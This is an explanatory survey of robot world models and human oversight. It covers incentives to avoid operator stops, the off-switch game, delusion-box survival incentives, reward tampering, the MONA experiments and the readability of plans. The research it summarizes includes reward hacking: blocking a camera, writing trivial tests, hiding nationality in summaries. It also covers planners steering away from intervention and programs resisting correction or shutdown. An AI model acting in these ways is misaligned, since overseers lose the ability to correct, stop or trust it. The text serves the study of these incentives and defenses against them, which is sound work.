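A person who can halt a robot arm, change its cost function or grade its work affects how the arm's plans turn out. An accurate model of the workplace may therefore have to predict that person as well as the box and the glass. *Resource Prediction for Humanoid Robots* (2014) describes an early example in which a robot moves objects from a table and stores probabilities for what a person entering the room will do. If the person reaches for an object on the table, the robot may have to abandon its task. Repeated encounters influence its later predictions.

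### When an intervention becomes a cost

Suppose an operator stops the arm when the glass seems to be in danger, and each stop adds 20 seconds. The planner minimizes only time. The model has learned from recordings how often the operator steps in.

| Plan | Predicted chance of a stop | Predicted cost | Effect on the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 50% | 4 + 10 = 14 | Breaks unless the operator stops the arm |
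| Detour | 0% | 6 | None |
| Straight path when the operator is less likely to step in | 5% | 4 + 1 = 5 | Breaks unless the operator stops the arm |

If the planner has only the first two plans to choose from, it takes the detour even though its cost function omits the glass, because the operator's habits make up for the omission. If the search also finds the third plan, the planner chooses it, because the cost is the same whether the operator has no reason to step in or has a reason but doesn't. A search for the lowest predicted cost is enough to produce this choice, without any instinct for self-preservation. The same reasoning applies to a person who corrects the cost function or scores the work.

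The argument holds only if the model predicts interventions, the robot's actions can affect them, the forecast reaches far enough to include them, and they change the cost. If the latent state stopped tracking the operator, the model could not predict the operator's interventions, but the arm would also be more likely to hit the operator.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working. In their model, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, who knows this value, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Being off is worth zero. The robot's goal is to maximise value for the person, so its incentive to wait is

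$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$.

Suppose the robot estimates a 75% chance that a push is worth 4 and a 25% chance that it is worth −6 because it would break a glass. Acting at once is worth 1.5 on average. If the person always decides correctly, they allow the good push and prevent the bad one, so waiting is worth 3 on average. The incentive to wait is the difference, 1.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

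People make mistakes. If the person in this example makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth $3 - 4.5\varepsilon$, and the robot should wait only if $\varepsilon$ is below one third. If the robot thinks the chance of harm is 1%, that threshold falls to about 1.5%. A robot that is certain the push is good has no reason to accept any risk of a mistaken stop. This is sometimes reasonable, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool, but a robot can also be certain and wrong.

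A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The model covers a single decision in which the person's choice is the only new information. If the robot could learn about $U$ in another way, it might do better to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the person's stated preferences as messages to the robot. The second paper keeps the central warning that a robot has less reason to defer when it is too certain of what an irrational person wants.

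Most of the planners described so far don't meet the uncertainty condition, because their cost function is fixed. An ensemble's predictions may differ on whether the glass will break, but if the cost function counts only time, the operator's objection doesn't add a cost for breaking it. The planner treats the stop as a delay, much like a power cut.

### Programs that can alter what they observe

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined giving a program a "delusion box", which sits between the program and the world and can replace incoming observations with any others the program specifies. They compared four idealised programs, one designed to collect reward, one to reach a goal, one to predict its observations correctly, and one to learn as much as possible about the world.

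They argued that the first three would use the box. For the reward-seeking program, whose reward runs from 0 to 1, they calculated that it would do so at the latest when

$$P(\text{box}) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

where $P(\text{box})$ is the probability it gives to the box's existence and $\bar r$ is the reward it expects without using the box. If it expects 0.5, it needs to be about 67% confident. If honest work already earns 0.9, it needs to be about 91% confident. The knowledge-seeking program would not use the box consistently, because it learns little from observations it has written itself.

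Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the program's code. In the special case they analysed, the reward-seeking program could use the box to get full reward for as long as its code stayed intact. Its best behaviour was therefore the same as that of a program designed only to survive. A supervisor who can modify or delete such a program threatens its reward.

These programs need unlimited computing power, so the results describe an ideal limit. Still, a planner like V-JEPA 2-AC has an objective of the relevant kind, since it scores actions by comparing a predicted view with a goal photograph. An action that makes the view match the photograph scores better whether or not the box has moved. V-JEPA 2-AC has little opportunity to make the view match without moving the box, because it plans one short gripper movement at a time.

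### Scoring the future by the present cost

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished tampering with the function that computes a program's reward from tampering with the information that function receives. They drew diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. A program can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Such a chain doesn't prove that the incentive exists.

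For the first kind of tampering, they analysed an older proposal, which is to score every predicted future by the function in force now. Written as a cost, with $\theta_t$ for the function's settings at step $t$ and $k$ for the present step, the planner replaces

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} c(s_t; \theta_t) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} c(s_t; \theta_k)$$

A plan that would replace the function with one that always returns zero now gains nothing, because the present function still scores the result.

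This doesn't always make a planner accept correction. Suppose the operator is about to add a penalty for breaking the glass, which would make the arm take the detour. The present function counts only time, so it scores the correction as a loss of 2 seconds. A planner that predicts its own later choices will count that loss and has an incentive to prevent the correction, while one that assumes its present function will stay in force won't count it.

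Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid world. The program should collect diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the program passes by, and the program can also change the function directly.

| How the program scores the future | Its best behaviour |
|---|---|
| By the function in force at each later step | Changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
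| By the present function, allowing for its own later changes of plan | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By the present function, as if it will stay in force | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

Ordinary model-predictive control resembles the last row, because it scores a whole sequence of actions by the present cost and assumes the robot will carry it out. That is reassuring about changes to the cost function, but less so about an off switch, because the result assumes that the cost function doesn't itself affect the state of the world. A stop does affect it, by leaving the arm motionless and the box short of its mark, and a model trained on recordings of stops can predict this.

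Another approach, close to the off-switch game, treats corrections as evidence about what people want. Everitt and colleagues showed that, under similar assumptions, the program's only incentive is to make this evidence more informative. That incentive could still lead to harm, for example if a machine forcefully interrogated its user.

One remedy for the second kind of tampering is to score the program's estimate of the world's state instead of its raw observations. If something covers the camera, a good model's estimate of the box's position shouldn't change. But the scoring function must then interpret that estimate correctly, which is again Byrnes's problem of writing a scoring function for latent states.

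### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed limiting how far ahead the training looks. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for its immediate reward plus everything that later follows. MONA replaces the second part with a person's judgement:

$$\text{ordinary: } \max_a \; r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[v(s')] \qquad \text{MONA: } \max_a \; r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

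Here $v(s')$ is the total reward expected from the next state $s'$ onwards, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without observing the action's consequences. MONA reinforces a sideways push if the overseer can see that it starts a sensible route around the glass, whereas ordinary training reinforces the push if it eventually led to a high score, for whatever reason.

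Farquhar and colleagues proved that this method removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards. It still leaves an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising. They tested the method on problems where cheating takes more than one step.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote trivial tests that bad code could pass | Wrote code that did better on independent tests |
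| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Encoded nationality in the summary | Made decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box |

The first two tasks used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had only two steps each. The third used a grid of 16 squares and allowed at most 50 steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data for this third task that ordinary training ended with a cheating rate of 91.5%, while the agent trained with MONA had a cheating rate of zero and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

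That success relied on perfect approval, computed from a policy that already behaved as intended. When Heath used approval learned from examples instead, the best version never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training (1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments). The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because a program that rarely completes the task may not have learned enough to cheat.

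MONA also gives up strategies that people can't recognise as good in advance. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. How much is lost depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that perfect approval leads to the best possible behaviour, and that approval based on an expert's expected results leads to behaviour at least as good as the expert's. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider monitoring a better first step.

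To keep MONA's protection, the overseer has to judge whether the step itself makes sense. A world model makes it tempting to run the model forward instead and approve the action if the predicted outcome looks good. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar on the loan task, using a frozen copy of the decision-maker to finish each case, and the dependence on nationality returned. With a perfect simulator, approval based on the outcome of the program's own simulated behaviour would create much the same incentives as ordinary training.

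### Evidence from physical robots

The theorems above concern idealised programs, and the experiments used language models or small grids. The closest physical evidence comes from Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*. They drove a small wheeled robot along sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control and took over when it hit something or left the sidewalk, or was about to. From 17.4 km of driving with 1,926 interventions, a network learned to predict the probability $\hat d$ of an intervention after each steering command. The planner then minimised

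$$C = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \hat d_{t+h} + \alpha \lVert a_{t+h} - g \rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the desired heading. The tests included no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero and the predicted interventions made up the entire cost.

On new sidewalks, the robot travelled an average of 87.5 metres between interventions, compared with 13.4 for a policy that imitated the recordings. It needed fewer interventions because it drove better. It could only steer, and its forward-facing camera probably gave it little information about the person following it, so it had few ways to affect that person's judgement. Its objective still can't distinguish good driving from mistakes the person missed, because the recording counts an overlooked failure as a success.

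Some planners model their own influence on people. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated car that chooses among several models of other drivers' behaviour, the most complex of which includes the car's effect on them. But there seems to be no published case of a deployed robot planner that predicts its supervisors and chooses actions to change whether they intervene. The incentive to do this follows mathematically when certain conditions hold, but nobody has shown that a working robot meets them all.

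### Do short horizons and narrow costs remove the incentive?

One reply is that robots plan only a few seconds ahead, toward objectives that have nothing to do with people. If the operator would stop the arm in the third second, a planner with a two-second horizon doesn't predict the stop, so it has no reason to make it less likely. It also has no reason to take the detour, because that reason came from predicting the stop.

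Farquhar and colleagues tested how the horizon affected behaviour in the camera world, where the program planned with an exact model of the grid. With perfect approval, a horizon of one step was enough for the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more common. With less accurate approval, the program needed a longer horizon to do the task, but some horizons still let it perform well without cheating. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons remained safe. In practice, designers won't know how many steps a harmful strategy needs, so they have to guess cautiously. Even a short horizon doesn't guarantee safety, because a program may take the first steps of such a strategy for unrelated reasons, leaving few enough steps to fit within its horizon.

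In V-JEPA 2-AC's pick-and-place tests, as in MONA, people supplied the foresight, in this case by choosing photographs of intermediate goals. Alrasheed and colleagues' results with an expert's subgoals suggest that this need not hurt performance. But someone has to provide the subgoals, and a system like H-JEPA, which generates its own, lacks the protection of having people choose them.

The length of a rollout can also understate how far ahead a system plans, because TD-MPC2 and Dreamer add a predicted value for later rewards at the end. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value. A supervisor's later decision can therefore affect the choice of action even if the rollout covers only a few steps. Farquhar and colleagues' version of a limited horizon gives no weight to rewards beyond the limit.

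Narrowing what the cost measures helps less than shortening the horizon. A cost that measures only the box's distance to the mark has no term for the operator, but a stop leaves the box short of the mark and so still raises the cost. Designers could stop counting cost at the moment of a predicted stop, but if cost accumulates with time, a plan that provokes an early stop would then receive a low cost. A designer who lengthens the horizon to find better detours should therefore treat the change as a safety decision and check again which of the supervisor's actions fall within the forecast or the value estimate added to it.

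## Can people read the plan before it is carried out?

An operator can veto a plan only if it exists before the robot moves and the operator can understand it. Where the plan can be found depends on the system's design. A planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC compares explicit rollouts, so its plan is a sequence of actions with a predicted latent state after each one. A world action model such as DreamZero generates a video together with its actions, and that video is the nearest thing it has to a visible plan. An ordinary policy outputs only its next commands. Any planning it does is *hidden planning*, which happens in its internal activity and doesn't appear in any output.

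A *faithful* plan display has to both match what the machine will do and reflect what determined its actions. A display can meet the first requirement without the second. Suppose one program picks a robot arm's movements and another then draws a video of them. The video may be accurate for months, but it has no influence on the movements and may stop matching them without warning in a new situation.

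### Turning a latent plan into pictures

To show people a latent plan, researchers usually train a second network, a decoder $D$, to redraw camera images $o$ from the latent states that the encoder $E$ computes for them:

$$\min_D \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(E(o)) - o \rVert^2$$

The decoder then converts the planner's predicted states $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_H$ into images one at a time, giving the operator a short video of the plan.

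A decoder trained this way does best by drawing the average of all the images that share a latent state. Suppose the latent state leaves out the glass, and a glass stood at a certain spot in a quarter of the matching training images. The decoder will draw a glass there at a quarter of full strength, whether or not the table has one. If the glass was there in 95% of those images, the decoder will draw an almost solid glass, even after the arm has knocked it over. A decoder built on an image generator avoids the blur by drawing one sharp possibility, which is worse for an operator because an invented glass looks exactly like a real one.

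Decoded pictures also leave things out. When Zhang and colleagues decoded H-JEPA's higher levels, the moving distractor faded from the pictures because the latent states had lost it.

Another problem is that the decoder learns from the latent states of real images, whereas a plan consists of predicted states, some of which may not correspond to any possible scene. The decoder still produces a picture from an impossible state, and that picture may show an ordinary-looking table. Engineers can test for this by encoding the picture again and measuring $\lVert E(D(\hat z)) - \hat z \rVert$. A large difference means that the picture misrepresents the plan. A small difference is less informative, because the encoder may ignore details that the decoder added. PlaNet's pictures are a somewhat better guide, because its training required the latent states to contain enough information to redraw the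 scene.

Even a perfect translation shows only what the model predicts. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a small test that gave a video world model 15 action sequences known to fail. Three volunteers watched the predicted clips without seeing the real outcomes, and the majority judged 8 of the 15 to be successes. The volunteers mostly agreed with one another, and none of them ever chose the option to answer "unclear". After the researchers modified the model to represent failures better, the volunteers judged none of the 15 clips to be successes. Watching the original clips more carefully would not have helped, because they did not show the failures.

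### Why the chosen plan won

Suppose two planners both show the operator a film of the box taking the detour around the glass. Planner A adds a 20-second penalty to any path that breaks the glass. Planner B, from the earlier example, counts only time but expects a 20-second stop on half of its straight runs.

| Planner | Situation | Cost of straight path | Cost of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
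| A | Operator present | 4 + 20 = 24 | 6 | Detour |
| B | Operator present | 4 + 10 = 14 | 6 | Detour |
| A | Operator away | 4 + 20 = 24 | 6 | Detour |
| B | Operator away | 4 | 6 | Straight |

The films are identical while the operator is in the room, and both are accurate. To tell the planners apart, the operator needs to see the rejected path and a breakdown of both costs, or to find out what each planner chooses when one condition changes.

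A cost is easy to break down if an engineer wrote it as a sum of terms. V-JEPA 2-AC's cost is a single distance between latent states, which doesn't divide into one part for the glass and another for the box. A planner that uses the cross-entropy method may also return an average of candidate plans without scoring that average, so the chosen plan may never have been compared with the alternatives. An engineer can still move the glass, run the planner again and see whether the plan changes.

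### Does the predicted video control the robot?

Ye and colleagues write that DreamZero "faithfully executes whatever trajectory the video predicts", including bad ones. This is good evidence that the video matches the actions, but the two could match because the same internal activity produces both. To find out whether the video influences the actions, researchers have to remove or alter the video.

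*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns from video but generates none while the robot works. It succeeded in 91.8% of trials on RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, compared with 90.6% and 91.3% for versions that did generate video. Leaving video out of the training as well lowered success to 83.8%, and to 10% on a real towel-folding task. Yuan and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from learning to predict video rather than from predicting it during the task. A robot can therefore do such tasks well without generating the kind of video an operator would watch.

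Six months later, *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) showed that this conclusion holds mainly for familiar conditions. The paper compared two versions of the same network that differed only in whether the actions could depend on the predicted future. On familiar simulated tasks, the versions succeeded in 97.8% and 96.9% of trials. The differences appeared under changed conditions, such as a moved camera, different lighting or a new starting position for the arm.

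| Test | Actions use a generated video | Actions use no future | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed surroundings | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| New tasks, known only from video | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |

Fast-WAM did equally well in RoboTwin's randomized scenes, but its training data included 25,000 demonstrations in randomized scenes, so those conditions were familiar too.

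Zhou and colleagues then varied how much of the video the network finished. The network normally removes noise from the video in ten passes. They stopped updating the video after the first pass, in which the network received only noise in place of the future frames, and used the network's internal activity from that pass to generate the actions. The first pass produced almost all of the improvement, and the other nine added at most 1.8 percentage points in any of the four tests. Simple-WAM, the last column of the table, uses only the first pass and trains the network to make better use of it.

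A prediction seems to help the robot in unfamiliar surroundings, where an operator would most want to see one. But the useful part of the prediction forms before there is a recognisable picture. The finished video an operator watches comes from the same network, but the robot mostly doesn't need it.

### Changing the video while the robot works

In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the predicted video in two designs whose actions can draw on it, including the joint design that DreamZero uses. Mixing noise into the content of the predicted frames changed the actions by less than 1% and had no substantial effect on success. Swapping the earlier and later parts of the prediction changed the actions by about 2% on familiar tasks and by 13% to 14% in changed surroundings, where success fell by 24% to 32%.

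These results suggest that the order of events in the video affects what the robot does, while fine visual detail has little effect. If the video shows the arm moving left and then forward, an operator has some reason to expect those movements in that order. A glass that stays upright in the video is weaker evidence that the robot has taken the glass into account. The experiment doesn't settle that point, because Tang and colleagues blurred the whole future with noise but didn't replace it with a different one. Supervisors could test it by deleting the glass from the predicted frames, or tipping it over, and checking whether the arm changes course.

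The video's influence also varies during a task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 trials of five long tasks on a real robot. When they prevented the actions from using the predicted future, a larger share of the failures occurred while the robot was searching for or approaching an object. They also disturbed different parts of the prediction and found that the approach depended more on frames further ahead, while grasping and placing depended more on the next few frames. The video is therefore probably a better guide to where the arm is heading than to how it will grip an object.

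An operator might prefer a heat map of the parts of the scene the network uses. The easiest kind to produce shows the network's attention, which is the weight it gives to each part of its input. *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) reports that these maps usually highlighted the rough area around the robot's hands. But attention doesn't show which areas affect the action, so the researchers changed the network's internal state at one location at a time and measured how much the predicted action changed. An operator's heat map needs to be based on measurements like these.

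### When the video and the actions disagree

In one example from *EVO-WAM* (2026), a robot has to put a blue stapler on a scale. The generated video shows the stapler on the scale. In a simulator, the accompanying actions moved the gripper toward the scale but left the stapler on the table. An operator relying on the video could have approved the plan without knowing that its actions would fail.

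In *Achieve What You Imagined*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They adapted a world action model to four tasks on a real robot arm, using 40 to 200 demonstrations of each. At several points during training, they generated videos and actions together, then used a separate world model to predict the results of the actions. As training went on, the share of generated videos that showed a completed task rose from 18% to 50%, while the share of the separate model's predictions that showed one stayed between 6% and 13%. The videos became more convincing without much apparent improvement in the actions.

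The real mismatch was probably smaller, because the separate model seems to have underestimated how often the actions would succeed. On the physical robot, the adapted model succeeded in 43.4% of trials on average, far more than forecast, although the two tests were not identical. Qiao and colleagues then trained the actions, but not the video, to produce results that resembled the video and the goal. Success on the real robot rose to 75.1%, and the mismatch narrowed. Developers can therefore train a robot to follow its displayed plan more closely, at least as judged by another model.

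A program can also check each plan before the robot moves. The method in *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) works out which movements would produce the generated video and compares them with the actions the network proposes. In the stapler example, a similar check rejected the plan. But even if the video and the actions agree, the real scene may not respond as predicted, for example because both are based on a wrong estimate of how slippery the box is.

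The predicted video and the actions can also leave out the same step. *Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models* (2026) describes robots that carry an object to the right place and then keep holding it. Each short video looks reasonable and fits the actions, but none shows the gripper opening. The same video generator showed the release when it produced one long clip instead of a series of short ones. An operator who approves each short clip separately may find nothing wrong while the robot fails to finish its task. A longer forecast would make the omission easier to notice.

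*GreenWAM* (2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for supervisors. It reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures in familiar simulated scenes and found that the network's video had correctly predicted what happened in 19. In those cases, the network generated the actions even though its video showed them failing, for example by stacking blocks in the wrong order or dropping an object beside its target. An operator who knew the task could have recognised these failures from the video, but perhaps only shortly before they happened, because each video covers only the next short sequence of movements.

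In scenes with new backgrounds, lighting and clutter, 13 of 20 failures came from how the network interpreted the scene. In some of these, the video didn't match what happened. In others, the robot grasped the wrong object and the video showed it doing so, which an operator could still have noticed. An inaccurate video was also a useful warning of failure. In the changed scenes, the robot succeeded in 85% of the episodes with the most accurate videos and 27% of those with the least accurate. Even when accuracy was measured over only the first 100 steps, episodes with accurate videos succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones.

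These findings qualify Ye and colleagues' claim that most of DreamZero's failures come from its videos. *GreenWAM*'s results suggest that the claim holds in unfamiliar scenes, but that in familiar ones the video is usually right and the failures come from the actions.

### Faster robots with less to watch

Generating a clear video takes time, so developers have a strong reason to skip it. Simple-WAM needs 75 milliseconds for each set of actions, compared with 287 for the version that finishes its video. *iWAM* (2026) also runs its video model once, starting from noise. It passes that model's internal activity to the part that chooses actions and never generates the future frames.

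DreamZero-Flash keeps only a rough video, which in training was on average an eighth of the way from noise to a clear image. A supervisor who wanted a clear picture would have to let the network keep refining the video after it had chosen the actions. The extra steps might fill in details that played no part in that choice, such as which side of the glass the box passes.

*GreenWAM* trains a faster copy of its policy that uses one step instead of four, cutting the time per decision from 135 to 35 milliseconds. On a real humanoid robot, the fast version completed 41 of 45 familiar instructions and the original completed 43. A developer looking only at these results would choose the fast version, but the comparison doesn't measure how well a person can judge the plan from each version's video.

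*When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares the predicted future with what the cameras record while the robot moves. The robot continues if the two agree, and the program makes a new plan if they don't. On six real tasks, this reduced the number of times the robot had to plan by 74% and raised success by about 9%. Fewer plans would give an operator more time to examine each one, but the comparison can detect an error only after the robot has started to act on it.

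### Plans inside a network that shows none

The clearest evidence of hidden planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player has to think ahead because boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez et al., 2019) trained a network to play the game using only rewards, with no world model or search procedure. The network had three layers with memory, which it ran three times before each move. It solved about 99% of ordinary test puzzles. On harder ones, making it wait a few turns before its first move raised its success rate by about five percentage points. The board didn't change during the wait, so the network must have used the extra computation to improve its choice of moves. We would expect this from a program that plans, but it doesn't reveal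 what the plan is.

Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found the plan inside a network of this type. They suspected that the network recorded, for each square of the board, the direction in which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. To test this, they trained *linear probes*, which calculate a weighted sum of the activity for each possible answer and choose the highest:

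$$\hat c = \arg\max_c \left( w_c^\top h + b_c \right)$$

Here $h$ is the activity at one square, and $c$ is one of five answers: up, down, left, right or never. Training finds the weights $w_c$ and $b_c$ for each answer. The probes predicted the network's later moves much better than similar probes given only the board. When the network had extra time at the start, the plan the probes read became more accurate.

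A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They then added the probe's own weights for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and the weights for a direction of travel at the start of the long one:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, w_c$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The board looked the same, but the network often took the long route. Changing the displayed plan therefore changed what the network did, and this kind of causal evidence is still missing for most robot videos.

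In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues obtained similar results with their own version of the network, which has about 1.3 million parameters. They also found that it sometimes walked in circles before a difficult puzzle. Giving it time to compute at the start removed many of these circles, so the network had apparently learned to pace to gain computing time. A supervisor could easily mistake this for a malfunction. In later work, the same group found that the network builds its plan by extending possible paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When paths conflict, it keeps the stronger one.

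*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examines the network that suggests moves for Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with the program's search switched off. On difficult puzzles with one clearly best sequence of moves, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. Replacing the activity at a single square with activity from a slightly different position had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move when a later move would end on that square. The puzzles were selected because they required looking ahead, so the study doesn't show how often the network does this in ordinary games.

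Researchers know much less about robot policies. Molinari and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, used probes on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, and could partly predict how its representation of the scene would change at the next step. This is evidence that the model makes a short forecast, but not that it forms a plan. No one seems to have published a study that involves reading a plan of several steps from a robot policy and then changing the robot's behaviour by editing that plan.

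Reading a robot arm's plan would be harder than reading one in Sokoban, where the researchers could guess in advance how a plan might look and had only five possible answers for each square. A robot arm moves continuously, and nobody knows which quantities its network would use to represent a route around a glass. A failed probe would therefore be weak evidence that the policy has no plan. Even a successful probe might show the supervisor an early version of the plan that the network is about to replace.

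### Does a capable agent have to contain a world model?

Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General Agents Need World Models*, proved that under certain conditions a policy's choices must contain a model of its surroundings, whatever its design. They consider an agent that receives goals made up of as many as $n$ steps. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe which goals it pursues can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

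$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The probability that an action has a given effect can be calculated from an agent's choices between goals. Suppose a push has a 0.1 probability of making a box twist. The agent must push the box 100 times, returning it to the same place after every push, and can choose one of two goals: the box twists at most $k$ times, or it twists more than $k$ times. A good agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it picks "more than $k$" when $k$ is 9 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 10, its choices imply that the box twists about 10 times in 100.

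If an agent always does as well as possible on goals of 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.04. For goals of 1,001 steps, it is at most about 0.013. So an agent that can handle longer goals must contain a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only one-step goals doesn't need to contain one.

So a supervisor can't rule out that a robot can predict the results of its actions just because its design has no separate world model. But the theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that it is possible to get from any state to any other. A broken glass violates the last condition, because the arm can't restore it. The agent must also do well at every goal of the required length, including pointless ones like counting twists, and no current robot comes close to that.

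The theorem is also about behaviour. It shows that the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct a model, but not where the network stores this information or whether it runs the model forward before acting. Unlike the Sokoban probes, it therefore can't be used to show people the robot's next plan.

### Facts that the display leaves out

Suppose the box stands between the camera and the glass, and the arm is about to push the box into the glass. The model's latent state includes the glass from earlier images, and in that state the model predicts that the glass will fall. The predicted video shows only the front of the box, so the operator doesn't learn about the glass even though every pixel is correct.

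Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. Their example is a program that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the predicted video will look normal. The program may still represent the theft, because it needed that information to predict the video.

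The natural remedy is to train a *reporter*, a network that reads the latent state and answers questions such as "will the glass break?" People provide the correct answers for training. But a reporter can fit those answers either by translating what the model represents or by predicting what a person would conclude from the video.

| Situation | What happens | Translating reporter | Person-imitating reporter |
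|---|---|---|---|
| Glass visible, arm misses it | Glass survives | "Survives" | "Survives" |
| Glass visible, arm hits it | Glass breaks | "Breaks" | "Breaks" |
| Glass hidden, arm hits it | Glass breaks | "Breaks" | "Survives" |

If the training data contain only the first two situations, both reporters get every answer right. Adding the third doesn't help if the people labelling it rely on the same video, because they will label it "survives" and training will penalise the reporter that answers correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the translating reporter, such as rewarding simple or fast ones, but for each they could describe a case where it might fail.

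With ordinary robots, someone can walk around the table and look, which the vault example rules out. Developers can stage collisions behind the box, record them with a second camera and train the reporter on the real outcomes. They can then test it on hidden objects that were not in its training data.

Experiments with language models give some reason to expect a reporter to work beyond its training examples. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) describes models trained to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Probes could often still extract the right answer from the models' internal activity. On a standard measure of accuracy, the best method recovered 89% of the difference between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. However, the researchers knew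 which question to ask, and a reporter trained to answer questions about glasses won't reveal that the arm is about to pinch a cable.

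## Can a world model be used to check another machine's actions?

A safety filter is a program that checks each action before a robot carries it out and replaces the dangerous ones. Because it needs only the proposed action, it can supervise a policy whose plan nobody can read. World models can also stand in for the real world when people test a machine before deploying it.

### How a safety filter works

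The filter repeats four steps while the robot works:

1. A controller proposes an action. The controller can be a policy, a planner or a person with a remote control.
2. The world model predicts the state that would follow.
3. The filter estimates whether the robot could still avoid failure from that state.
4. If it could, the robot carries out the proposed action. If not, the filter substitutes the action that it rates safest.

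The third step has to look beyond the next state, because a failure can become unavoidable before it happens. Suppose the arm is pushing the box straight at the glass at 15 cm per second. At ten commands a second, each command moves the box 1.5 cm, and the box slides another 0.6 cm after the arm stops. When the box is 2 cm from the glass, one more push would leave a gap of 0.5 cm. The glass would still be intact, but the arm can't pull the box back, so the box would slide into the glass whatever the arm did next.

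*Reachability analysis* is the branch of control theory that identifies such states. It gives each state $z$ a safety value:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a} V(z')\right\}$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the current safety margin, which is negative once a failure has happened, and $z'$ is the state predicted to follow action $a$. $V(z)$ is therefore the smallest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. In the example, $\ell$ is the gap in centimetres. After the extra push, $\ell$ would be 0.5 but $V$ would be −0.1, so the filter blocks that push and stops the arm. The box comes to rest 1.4 cm from the glass.

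### Learning to prevent spills

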